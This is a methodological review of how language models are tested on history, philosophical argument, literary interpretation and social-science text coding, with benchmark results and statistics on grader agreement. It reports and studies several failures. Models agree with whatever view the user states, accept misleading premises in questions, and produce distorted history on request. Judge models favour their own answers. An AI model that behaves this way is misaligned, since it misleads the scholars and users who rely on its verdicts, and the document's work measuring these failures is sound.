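The rubrics mostly reward expected facts, which make up 59% of the criteria and, going by the published point values, about 62% of the points available outside the essays. Accounts of scholars' views make up about 1.5% of those points, so a model could become much better at historiography with little change in its score.

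The models did worst on those criteria. The best model, GLM-4.6, met about 23% of them, and most met between 2% and 12%. There were only 97 such criteria, so the 95% interval for the best result runs from about 15% to 32%, even if the criteria were independent.

Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't resolve conflicts between historical records. But they define the category by whether an answer presents scholars' views and connects them. In one sample question, a model earns 5 points for mentioning that Naitō Konan saw a fundamental change in the examinations between the Tang and Song dynasties. Whether a model knows Naitō's view doesn't show whether it can reconcile two conflicting chronicles.

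The benchmark also excludes some of the questions that would test historical judgment most severely. The historians discarded any that were too easy, too subjective or so contested that they couldn't set stable criteria. This was reasonable, because a rubric that historians can't agree on produces meaningless scores. The reference answers list rival views on some unsettled issues, but the benchmark tests only the parts of keju history where experts can agree on what a good answer contains.

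The marking is also open to some doubt. Gao and colleagues compared six possible judge models with historians on a sample of 50 answers and chose DeepSeek-R1, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with the historians'. A version of DeepSeek-R1 also took the test and came second, with 26.87, by its own marking. Judge models can favour answers in their own style, though nothing published about this test shows that this happened.

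Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. If a judge gave every answer exactly ten points less than the historians did, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The 0.77 is therefore some support for the order of the models, but much weaker support for the scores themselves, including the 28.

About 20 history professors and doctoral students averaged 29.33 from memory and 60.67 when they could look things up. Even then, they missed almost 40 points, which suggests that these scores aren't comparable to school marks. Gemini 3 Pro got 34.17 in this comparison, well above its score in the main results, so the questions were presumably different.

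The widest gap was in explaining terms, where historians with books scored 74 and the best model scored 36.9. Historians without books scored 35, so most of the difference probably comes from looking things up. In a separate experiment, the models received passages from Chinese Wikipedia, but more passages didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 27.35 with ten passages to 25.51 with a hundred. But Wikipedia is a poor substitute for the archives and monographs behind the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with a proper library would compare with a historian who has one.

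### The effect of thinking

ProHist-Bench ran three of its models both with and without a reasoning trace ("thinking"). This fills a small part of the gap that Ferdinan and colleagues found in the testing of reasoning models on history.

| Model | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Evidence criteria met without thinking | Evidence criteria met with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.71 | 26.73 | 27% | 25% |
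| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.77 | 18.72 | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.07 | 14.08 | 17% | 21% |

Thinking raised GPT-5.2's score by three points and made almost no difference to the other two models. The last two columns show how often answers met the criteria for reasoning from evidence, where thinking ought to help most. On those criteria, GPT-5.2 did better with thinking, but the other two did slightly worse.

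The score of 26.71 for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking is doubtful, because a more detailed table in the same paper lists it as 29.29. The higher figure is more plausible, since the model's scores on the three separate tasks are all above 27 and so can't average 26.71. If 29.29 is right, thinking lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by about two and a half points, and Gemini without thinking has the best score on the benchmark, rather than Qwen3-235B.

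Differences of this size are hard to interpret without confidence intervals. If the gain or loss from thinking varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change over 360 questions would have a 95% interval of about ±2 points. GPT-5.2's gain and Gemini's loss would then both be barely distinguishable from chance.

Gao and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning is essential for difficult questions. The average score fell from 20.89 on the general questions to 8.39 on the hard ones, and scores fell less for models with thinking, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B. But Qwen3-235B ran only with thinking, so we can't tell how much of its result came from thinking and how much from the model's other strengths.

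The wording of the prompt mattered much more. One version told models to cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and to list competing views where historians disagree. With this prompt, Kimi K2, which always ran with thinking, rose from 22.79 to 36.10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12.99 to 26.01.

Gao and colleagues say that prompts like this activate an expert identity. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to include the kinds of detail the rubric rewards. Either way, Claude can't have learned any history between the two runs, so its score of 13 was a poor measure of what it knew. An instruction to reason step by step helped less, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 18.77 to 24.01, while a prompt to answer as a senior historian raised it to 28.76.

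This evidence is limited but useful to a historian choosing how to run a model. She can try giving the model a list of what a complete answer should contain before paying for longer reasoning traces.

### The Polish school-leaving exam

The *matura* is the exam that Polish students take at the end of secondary school. Trzoss and colleagues gave eight models the official history papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. These had essay topics and 112 short-answer questions, many with a source such as a text, map or photograph. Each model answered everything three times, and an experienced matura examiner checked the marking.

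Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.2%. Students averaged 44.1%, and the weakest model did as well as or better than about 94% of them.

The exam is designed to distinguish between students and is much worse at distinguishing between models. Students had most trouble with questions that combined a photograph and a text, but the models answered these most consistently. The exam papers and official answers are also online, so the models may have trained on them. Trzoss and colleagues found only modest differences between years, even though the 2023 paper had been available longest. This doesn't rule out contamination.

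Most of the models did worse on Polish history than on the history of the rest of the world, by up to 10.8 percentage points, though the gap was negligible for the top two. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. It ranked above GPT-5.4 overall but below it on the Polish questions.

The models got few questions wrong, but those questions are more informative than the ones they got right. Trzoss and colleagues reviewed the answers that earned no points and found two recurring errors.

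The first mistake, which they call source decontextualization, is to reason from what a source says without asking who produced it and when. On one question from the 2024 paper, the models had to put sources in chronological order. Six of the eight relied on the events in the texts instead of the circumstances in which the authors wrote, and failed in all three runs. A modern textbook about the Crusades is a newer source than a Renaissance pamphlet about the printing press, even though it describes earlier events. This mistake could do real damage in archival research, where historians often need to establish a document's date and purpose.

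The second error is temporal disorientation. The models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order, especially on questions about communist Poland. In a question from 2025, they had to work out from extracts which of three documents came first. They recognised the documents, but only three models got the order right every time. GPT-5.4 got it right once in three attempts, and the other four never did.

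The essay scores are a reason for caution about how examiners score arguments. Seven of the eight models got close to full marks. But some topics called for an argument against the stated thesis, and the models tended to agree with it. GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of the relevant essays. Essays with the wrong stance averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those with the right stance averaged 14.69.

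A historian couldn't tell from that mark whether a model had answered the question. Similarly, the model with the highest essay score on ProHist-Bench, 87.08, scored only 17.71 on the historical questions. Models are good at following the kind of rules in its essay rubric, which rewards correct structure, period style and avoiding the characters in emperors' names that candidates were forbidden to write.

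### Requests to rewrite history

A model may contain accurate information about an event and still leave it out of what it writes. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and the other a documented distortion by a government or political movement. They then had five medium-sized models write about each event in 11 formats, including a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account.

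With neutral prompts, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of responses were not. When the prompt explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the figure rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%.

The second result is less surprising given that a request for distorted history can be legitimate. A teacher might ask for a Soviet-style account of a nuclear accident for her students to critique. The test measures compliance, which is a problem mainly when users don't realise that their prompts contain a distortion. This could happen when a historian asks a model to summarise the evidence for her theory.

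The errors under neutral prompts matter more for research. Outright endorsement of the revisionist account was rare, making up at most 4.2% of non-factual responses. For most models, the most common fault was omission or euphemism, such as describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". A fact-checker checking such a text sentence by sentence may find nothing false. To catch the problem, she needs a list of what the account should contain, which is an argument for rubrics like those in ProHist-Bench despite their faults.

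The rate of non-factual responses also varied by format. It was highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Historians who want a reliable summary should probably ask for a structured record, and write texts such as museum labels themselves.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. No professional historians helped write the accounts or judge the responses. The judges also differed greatly. For the same GPT-4.1-mini responses, one judge put the non-factual share at 8.3% and another at 28.2%.

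Some failures may not be revisionism. In the paper's example, the prompt for a museum label mentioned a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957 but didn't name it. The accident was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded, but the model wrote about a burst dam. Inventing an accident is a serious error, but the model didn't repeat the false account that Soviet officials wanted people to believe.

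### Reading a benchmark as a source

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, recommends treating benchmarks much as historians treat contradictory accounts, by asking who produced each one, for what purpose and from what material. He compared five benchmarks that test historical skills and found that performance collapsed when the test data were free of contamination, when the questions covered the whole world instead of the West, and when models had to write answers instead of choosing them. He concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but that even the leading ones cannot yet reason historically.

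The point about contamination is hard to dispute, but the other two patterns don't hold everywhere. Models did badly on HiST-LLM, which is multiple-choice, and extremely well on the matura, which has many written answers. In the Polish results, most models also did better on the rest of the world than on Poland, which complicates the contrast between Western and global history. How much people have written about a subject, and in which languages, may predict performance better than its location.

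Some of the remaining differences between benchmarks come from who made them and why. The Seshat team built its database to test theories about how complex societies develop, so its experts have concentrated on reviewing data about social complexity and warfare. The Polish examination board needed questions that thousands of teenagers could answer and examiners could mark consistently. Neither set out to measure whether a language model can do historical research.

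Hutchinson's conclusion about reasoning goes further than these scores support. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 correctly answered the matura question about the order of three documents in every run. They may have reasoned out the order, or they may have remembered the dates or even the official answer. A researcher could test this with three unpublished documents whose order depends on clues about their authors rather than on the events described.

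## Judging philosophical argument and interpretation when experts disagree

Philosophers and literary critics often disagree about whether an argument works or a reading is sound, so a scholar testing a model on such questions has no single answer key. She can still check some parts of the model's work herself and have experts grade the rest.

### What she can check and what needs judgment

In Act 3 of *Othello*, Othello says of Desdemona, "Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee." *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) asked models to explain how the speech demonstrates his jealous suspicions. It doesn't, because he has none yet, as anyone can confirm by reading the play. But the benchmark's ideal answer also calls his affection unambiguous. Othello goes on to say that when he stops loving her "Chaos is come again", and a critic might well hear foreboding in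 that, though whether she is right is a matter of judgment.

Some philosophical mistakes are just as easy to check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a short argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is wrong because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. The moral claim comes in with the second premise. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, with a fluent explanation.

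A scholar can test whether an inference is valid by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. She can check a quotation against the edition, and she can check whether a model has stated an opposing view fairly by asking someone who holds that view whether they accept the summary. An argument can pass such checks and still have no philosophical value. For example, "If Kant was right, then Kant was right" is valid and fair to everyone but worthless as philosophy. Importance, originality and the soundness of a reading all need judgment.

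The evaluator should do the checks first because they take little effort, and should report the results separately from her score for the interpretation. If she averaged the two, an elegant reading could make up for an invented quotation.

### Three ways to grade the rest

In blind grading, the experts don't know whether a person or a model wrote what they are reading. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of every critique except some early ones from their raters, but admit that the raters could often tell when a model had written it. A scholar can test the blinding by asking graders to guess whether a person or a model wrote each essay. If they guess much better than chance, their opinion of AI may have affected the grades.

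She should also agree on the criteria with her graders before anyone reads an essay. Cooper and colleagues rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including centrality (how much the point it attacks matters to the argument) and strength (how successfully it attacks that point). Separate scores show where raters differ, but they can also create disagreements that don't matter. One rater gave a critique of approval voting 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of these scores are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. They disagreed only about how much of the critique's weakness to attribute to each criterion, so the team multiplies the two scores before comparing raters.

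The third procedure is to mix human work with the model's before grading, because a grade means little without a comparison. An early example is a 2023 study by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser. They trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, experts on Dennett's work saw his answer alongside four from the model. They picked his 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, while people recruited online regardless of background were close to chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, similarly concludes that models imitate philosophical reasoning well enough to convince non-specialists but that professionals notice differences.

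The Dennett study, though, tested how well a model could imitate Dennett, not the quality of its answers. An expert could pick the model's answer because it sounded like Dennett while thinking it was bad philosophy. A scholar who wants to know whether a model's essays are good should have experts grade them alongside human essays on the same questions.

### How much agreement to expect

Suppose two philosophers read the same 100 essays and decide whether the argument in each is sound. Each calls 70 of the 100 arguments sound, and they agree on 80.

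| | B says sound | B says unsound |
|---|---|---|
| A says sound | 60 | 10 |
| A says unsound | 10 | 20 |

Some of this agreement would happen by chance, since both usually say "sound". Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each philosopher gave the same number of "sound" and "unsound" verdicts but assigned them to essays at random. Both would say "sound" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "unsound" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the philosophers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. With only 100 essays, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

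The correction makes a large difference for a model that calls every essay sound. Such a model agrees with each philosopher 70% of the time, which is not far below 80%, but its kappa is 0.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If each philosopher had called 90 essays sound and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be slightly negative. She should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa.

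These numbers limit how much agreement she can require of a model. A model that agrees with philosopher A on 80 essays matches A as often as the other philosopher did. No model can agree with A on more than 90 essays and also with B on more than 90, because every verdict on the 20 essays where they split contradicts one of them. No model could therefore reach 95% agreement with both, and one that reached 95% with A alone would probably have learned A's tastes.

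A model could match the philosophers' rate of agreement and still be worse than either of them. Suppose it contradicts both on ten of the 80 essays where they agree, and agrees with each of them on half of the other 20. It then agrees with each philosopher on 80 essays, as often as they agree with each other. But it is probably wrong on the ten essays where it contradicts both, so she should read those first.

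Social scientists often set a minimum level of agreement between graders. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) uses the standard thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic: at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for confirmatory ones. Alpha would be about 0.53 for the two philosophers, below both thresholds. In a coding project, this would be a reason to rewrite the instructions, but in philosophy the instructions may be fine and the essays hard to grade. The best way to find out is to have the graders discuss the essays they disagreed on.

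### Tests of philosophical argument

Cooper and colleagues had four raters independently score all 52 critiques in a sample, and two others score some. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements came from different interpretations of the texts or ideas of how much detail a refutation needs, and only three remained large at the end. Even raters who held opposite views about a conclusion came to agree closely on the strength of an argument against it. This supports the team's main assumption that philosophers can grade arguments more reliably than they can settle philosophical questions.

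The full dataset has 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Models rated the critiques by the same criteria, and the team measured the weighted average gap between their ratings and those of Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly all of them. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from Cooper noticeably more than her colleagues did. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average gap from her was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Comparisons with two other raters gave similar results. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

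The result depends heavily on one person's judgment. A model could also do well by recognising a critique's style, because models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques and the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. The model only had to judge philosophy, so a good score wouldn't show that it can write any.

Reasoning traces made little difference. The team also measured how often models misordered two critiques of the same text, weighting errors more heavily when the human scores were further apart. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 (lower is better), while Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Random ratings scored 0.173. Cooper and colleagues suspect that skill learned mainly from mathematics and code doesn't carry over to philosophy, but the experiment doesn't test this.

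*ArgBench* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested five families of models on 46 existing argumentation tasks. Judging the quality of an argument was the hardest skill, and asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best way to prompt for it. But prompting an ordinary model to reason is different from using one trained to do so, and many of the tasks are older and simpler than Cooper's.

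### Tests of close reading

The *Othello* question is one of 236 in the LALA benchmark. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each. Six of the authors then scored the answers of 17 models from 0 to 2 for coverage of the ideal answer, accuracy and relevance. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%.

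The models averaged 45.1% on questions about argumentation and 35.1% on the 40 questions about literary analysis. These averages include two base models, which were trained only to predict text and scored less than 3% overall. But even if those two scored zero on the literary questions, the other 15 would average only about 40%.

One question asked models to analyze how Hamlet's soliloquy changed when it was rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot. All 17 models scored zero because they didn't adequately explain how the new style altered the meaning and turned the speech into parody. Across literary questions, the judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage. The answers were usually on topic, but they left out much of what the question's author wanted and got some of the rest wrong.

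The main difficulty with these scores is that they depend on how much each question's author expected. Where a literary question allowed several reasonable interpretations, the assessors looked for the points its author considered necessary, so a critic who heard foreboding in Othello's speech might also lose marks. There is only one published human score for each of the 4,012 answers, so the scores don't show how often two assessors would have disagreed. Without knowing that, or how other literary scholars would score, it is hard to say how far 72.3% falls short of expert work. The comparison between models and the list of questions that nearly all of them failed are more useful.

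### When step-by-step reasoning makes things worse

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more upvotes. The best were right 78% of the time. When the team trained models to write out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, reached 73%. It wrote an explanation before each verdict, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning hurt its accuracy too. Upvotes measure popularity, which a literary critic may not care about.

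*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of narrative structure, is closer to criticism. Models had to label the events in chapters of fiction by role. In the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*, for example, the White Rabbit running past moves the plot forward, the sister's reading adds detail, and Alice's thinking delays the action. Models also had to identify which other event each event depends on. The table below gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false answers.

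| Model | Roles, without thinking | Roles, with thinking | Dependencies, without thinking | Dependencies, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
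| Doubao 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Thinking lowered the score for roles in five of the seven models. It also lowered the score for dependencies in five, but greatly raised it in the two GPT models. Gains that large may come more from following the required format than from understanding fiction.

The human annotators also had trouble with roles, where their consistency was 0.49, compared with 0.76 on dependencies. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the openness of literary interpretation. They may be right, but the annotators were students with a background in language technology, and trained critics might have agreed more.

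On LALA, DeepSeek R1 scored 49.1% and DeepSeek V3, a related model without the reasoning training, scored 40.5%. The results are too mixed to show that reasoning generally harms interpretation.

Reasoning might help models with some kinds of meaning and hurt with others. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) sets out to test the hypothesis that reasoning improves inferences that depend on a particular situation but leads models to drop default inferences and read sentences literally. Most readers told that some of the guests left, for example, infer by default that not all of them did. Until the evidence is clearer, a scholar should run a sample of her own passages with and without reasoning, if the model allows it, and have experts grade the answers blind.

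### Agreement with the user

A model that praises whatever its user believes will sometimes agree with the experts by luck. The standard check is to state opposite views in otherwise identical prompts. For example, critics have long disagreed about whether the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real or the governess imagines them. A scholar can ask which reading the text supports better, once after "I think the ghosts are real" and once after "I think the governess imagines them", each time in a new conversation. If the model agrees with her both times, its verdict is not evidence for either reading, though the passages it cites may still be useful.

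One story isn't enough to measure the tendency. Suppose she has 50 short philosophical arguments and asks twice whether each is sound, first saying that she finds it convincing and then that she doesn't. The model calls 34 sound when she says she is convinced and 22 when she says she isn't. Sixteen verdicts changed, 14 to match her stated opinion and two to oppose it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

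She should add a version with no opinion to see which of her views moves the model. She should also leave out the reasons for her opinion, because a model that changes its verdict for a good reason isn't flattering her. Another version could attribute the opinion to "a reviewer" to show whether the model defers only to its user or to any opinion in the prompt. The opinion may not appear in the reasoning trace, so she needs to compare the verdicts.

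False assumptions in a question can have the same effect as a stated opinion. Another LALA prompt asks models to show how the word "honest" in *Othello* resolves into unambiguous praise of the hero. Models averaged just 25.4% in the category that includes misleading premises and deliberately altered wording. On the Polish exam, models also tended to agree with the thesis they were given. Scholars should therefore check whether a question already contains an interpretation before putting it to a model.

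### Judge models and their biases

Experts are expensive, so many tests use a judge model instead. Zaghouani lists three well-known biases in these models. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it.

A scholar can easily correct for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Fein and colleagues did. Length bias is harder to correct because readers may also prefer longer answers. In the Reddit data, the longer story was more popular in 65% of pairs. A judge trained on data that kept this imbalance strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

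A scholar can guard against self-preference by using a judge from a different company than the models it grades. In LALA, the human assessors ranked GPT-5.6 Sol third, behind Gemini, but Sol ranked itself second. This looks like self-preference but may not be, because Sol graded answers to reworded questions and the humans graded the original answers.

A weak judge can also fail to understand the answer. In one LALA question, Rob gives Jane a gardener's telephone number. She asks where he got it, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. He is pretending that she means his shirt, because an eye-catching garment can be called a "number". One model's explanation was that Rob had bought a record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B gave this invented story full marks, with the comment that it covered the ideal answer, while Sol gave it zero.

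The two judges graded the same 36,227 responses and gave the same score to 66.5% of them. Their weighted kappa, which counts a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap, was 0.582. When the judges differed, Qwen usually gave the higher score. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second of the 17 models, while both Sol and the humans ranked it eleventh.

Sol ranked the models much as the humans did, agreeing with them on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. But Sol's scores were about six points lower on average, and on individual questions they differed from the human score by at least one point out of two in 20.7% of cases. Some of those differences will come from the different answers. A scholar could reasonably use Sol to choose between models, but she still shouldn't let it decide whether a particular reading of a poem is sound. Before using any judge, she should have experts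 grade a sample of the same answers and calculate the kappa between them and the judge.

### Can interpretation be benchmarked at all?

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that no comprehensive set of tests could measure how well models handle culture. They give three reasons. Meaning depends on context, so *Huckleberry Finn* means something different to a reader today than it did to a nineteenth-century American. Several interpretations can be valid without anyone having to choose between them. And ambiguity is often part of a work's value, so a test that rewards a model for resolving it may reward a bad reading.

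Zaghouani also describes models as hermeneutic instruments, because their training affects which parts of a text seem important or plausible. He cites research in which models used Western foods, drinks and personal names too often when completing Arabic sentences. In related work, models' performance on Arab and Western subjects differed less when researchers tested the models in English. A scholar of Arabic politics who checks her model only in English may therefore miss the problem.

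This is a strong argument against a single score for interpretation but a weaker one against testing, which neither paper rejects. Kommers and colleagues want tests that run over several exchanges, involve people and take account of cultural context. Zaghouani proposes numerical measures, such as the distance between a model's answers and those of a country's population in the World Values Survey.

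*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) describes how a test of interpretation might work. Literary scholars would help write the questions, and several people would answer each one to illustrate different approaches, but the model could respond in other ways. If it offered an unexpected reading, someone would check that reading against the text and the task. The test would also use long passages, because a later scene can undermine a reading that seemed right at first.

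For the *Othello* speech, such a test could accept both tenderness and foreboding and still reject jealousy. It would take more work than comparing answers with a key, since experts would have to read every unexpected answer, and it wouldn't establish which accepted reading is best. Grading answers one at a time also wouldn't show whether a model keeps giving everyone the same defensible reading. To check, a scholar can ask the model the question 20 times and count the different readings.

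## Checking machine-coded texts and correcting the estimates

In an invented example, a political scientist has 10,000 social media posts by politicians and wants to know what share of them are populist. A reasoning model classifies 3,000 of them, or 30%, as populist. Trained coders then label a random sample of another 500 posts from the same source, and the model's labels match theirs on 450, an accuracy of 90%. That accuracy doesn't show that the 30% estimate is right or that she can use the labels to compare parties.

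### How a model assigns a category

For each post, the researcher sends the model a codebook (definitions of the categories), the text of the post and a request for a label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the model predicts the label token by token, like any other text. If it gives "populist" a probability of 60% and "not populist" 40%, it will label the post populist in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 69% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the more likely label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends temperatures between 0 and 0.3 for coding. Lower temperatures make the labels easier to reproduce but no more likely to be right.

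A program then has to find the label in the model's answer. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that if this fails, the result can be a wrong label instead of an error message. They tested 19 language models, and none of the services that ran them returned usable token probabilities, so a researcher usually can't see which posts were close calls, such as a 60–40 split between two labels. She can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text and may be badly calibrated.

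### ContentBench and sarcasm

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 cheap models on ContentBench, a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic posts about academic papers. The model must classify each post as genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, a neutral question or a description of standard procedure.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, with instructions to make them easy for people to interpret and hard for models. Both models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labeled the posts, and Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label. He also read every post to catch obvious mistakes. Half of the benchmark has 100 posts from each category. The other half contains only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misread.

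| Model | Agreement with jury | Hard sarcasm recognised | Cost per 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8% | 100% | $5.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | $5.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98.4% | 99.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 25.8% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 40.5% | 4.6% | $0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 4.2% | $0.30 |

Haman ran the tests in September 2025, so the models and prices are out of date, but even then cost was not a major obstacle. Small models that can run on a researcher's own computer did much worse.

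Most of the difference came from sarcasm. On the balanced half, the average model correctly labelled 52% of the sarcastic posts but at least 93% of the posts in every other category. One sarcastic post gave exaggerated praise to a trial of mindfulness exercises that had raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100, with a p-value of 0.049. Only 11 of the 59 models labelled the post as sarcastic, and the rest treated it as sincere praise.

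Since 600 of the 1,000 posts are sarcastic, a program that called everything sarcastic would score 60% overall and beat 25 of the models. The scores near 100% also call for some caution, because they measure agreement with three other models, two of which wrote the posts, on cases clear enough for all three to agree. Haman acknowledges that this isn't the same as matching trained human coders. The political scientist's posts will include borderline cases, which ContentBench excludes by design.

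### Errors that follow the variable under study

Mistaking sarcasm for praise is a systematic error that can distort comparisons. Suppose 30% of comments on papers are sincere praise in both sociology and chemistry, but 20% are sarcastic in sociology and only 5% in chemistry. A model that recognizes half the sarcasm and labels the rest as praise will label 40% of comments as praise in sociology and 32.5% in chemistry, making sociologists look more appreciative when the two fields differ only in their use of sarcasm.

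The political scientist could have the same problem. Suppose half of her 10,000 posts come from government parties and half from the opposition, and 24% of the posts in each group are populist. The model tends to mistake criticism of ministers for populism, so most of its false positives are opposition posts.

| | Truly populist | Missed by the model | Wrongly marked | Total the model marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
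| Government posts | 24% | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| Opposition posts | 24% | 2% | 14% | 36% |

The model is 96% accurate on government posts and 84% accurate on opposition posts, an average of 90%. But it has produced a false 12-point gap between the parties. The usual 95% interval for that gap would be about ±1.8 points, so the result would look conclusive. Coding a million posts would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

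Errors that affect both groups equally do less harm. If p is the true share of populist posts in a group, then

share marked = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

where sensitivity is the share of populist posts that the model catches. If both groups have a sensitivity of 92% and a false positive rate of 11%, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 0.92 − 0.11, or 0.81. A true gap of 10 points will show up as about 8. She might miss a small difference, but errors like these don't tend to create a difference or reverse one.

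Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others, so a researcher needs to count errors separately for each group she plans to compare. Haman cites a study in which models' errors in coding interviews correlated with the characteristics of the people interviewed.

### Changing the model or the prompt

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine coding leads to the wrong statistical conclusion. They ran 37 coding tasks from published social science through 18 models, with at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and another with the model's labels, and compared the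 conclusions.

GPT-4o did best. When the human labels showed no significant difference, it found one 26.3% of the time. When they did show a difference, it missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. The team gave hypotheses with and without a real difference equal weight, so the overall error rate is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest models reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. (The recommendations at the end of the paper give slightly lower figures, 27% for large models and 47% for the smallest.)

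High accuracy helped but wasn't enough to ensure correct conclusions. On one essay-coding task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

This also makes cheating easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible in 69.7% of cases. A reader who saw only the published combination could not detect the cheating.

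The 31% partly reflects how strictly the study counts errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the study counts an error even though the two results are nearly the same. Error rates peaked at close to 70% near the significance threshold, but they stayed high further from it, so borderline cases can't fully explain the 31%.

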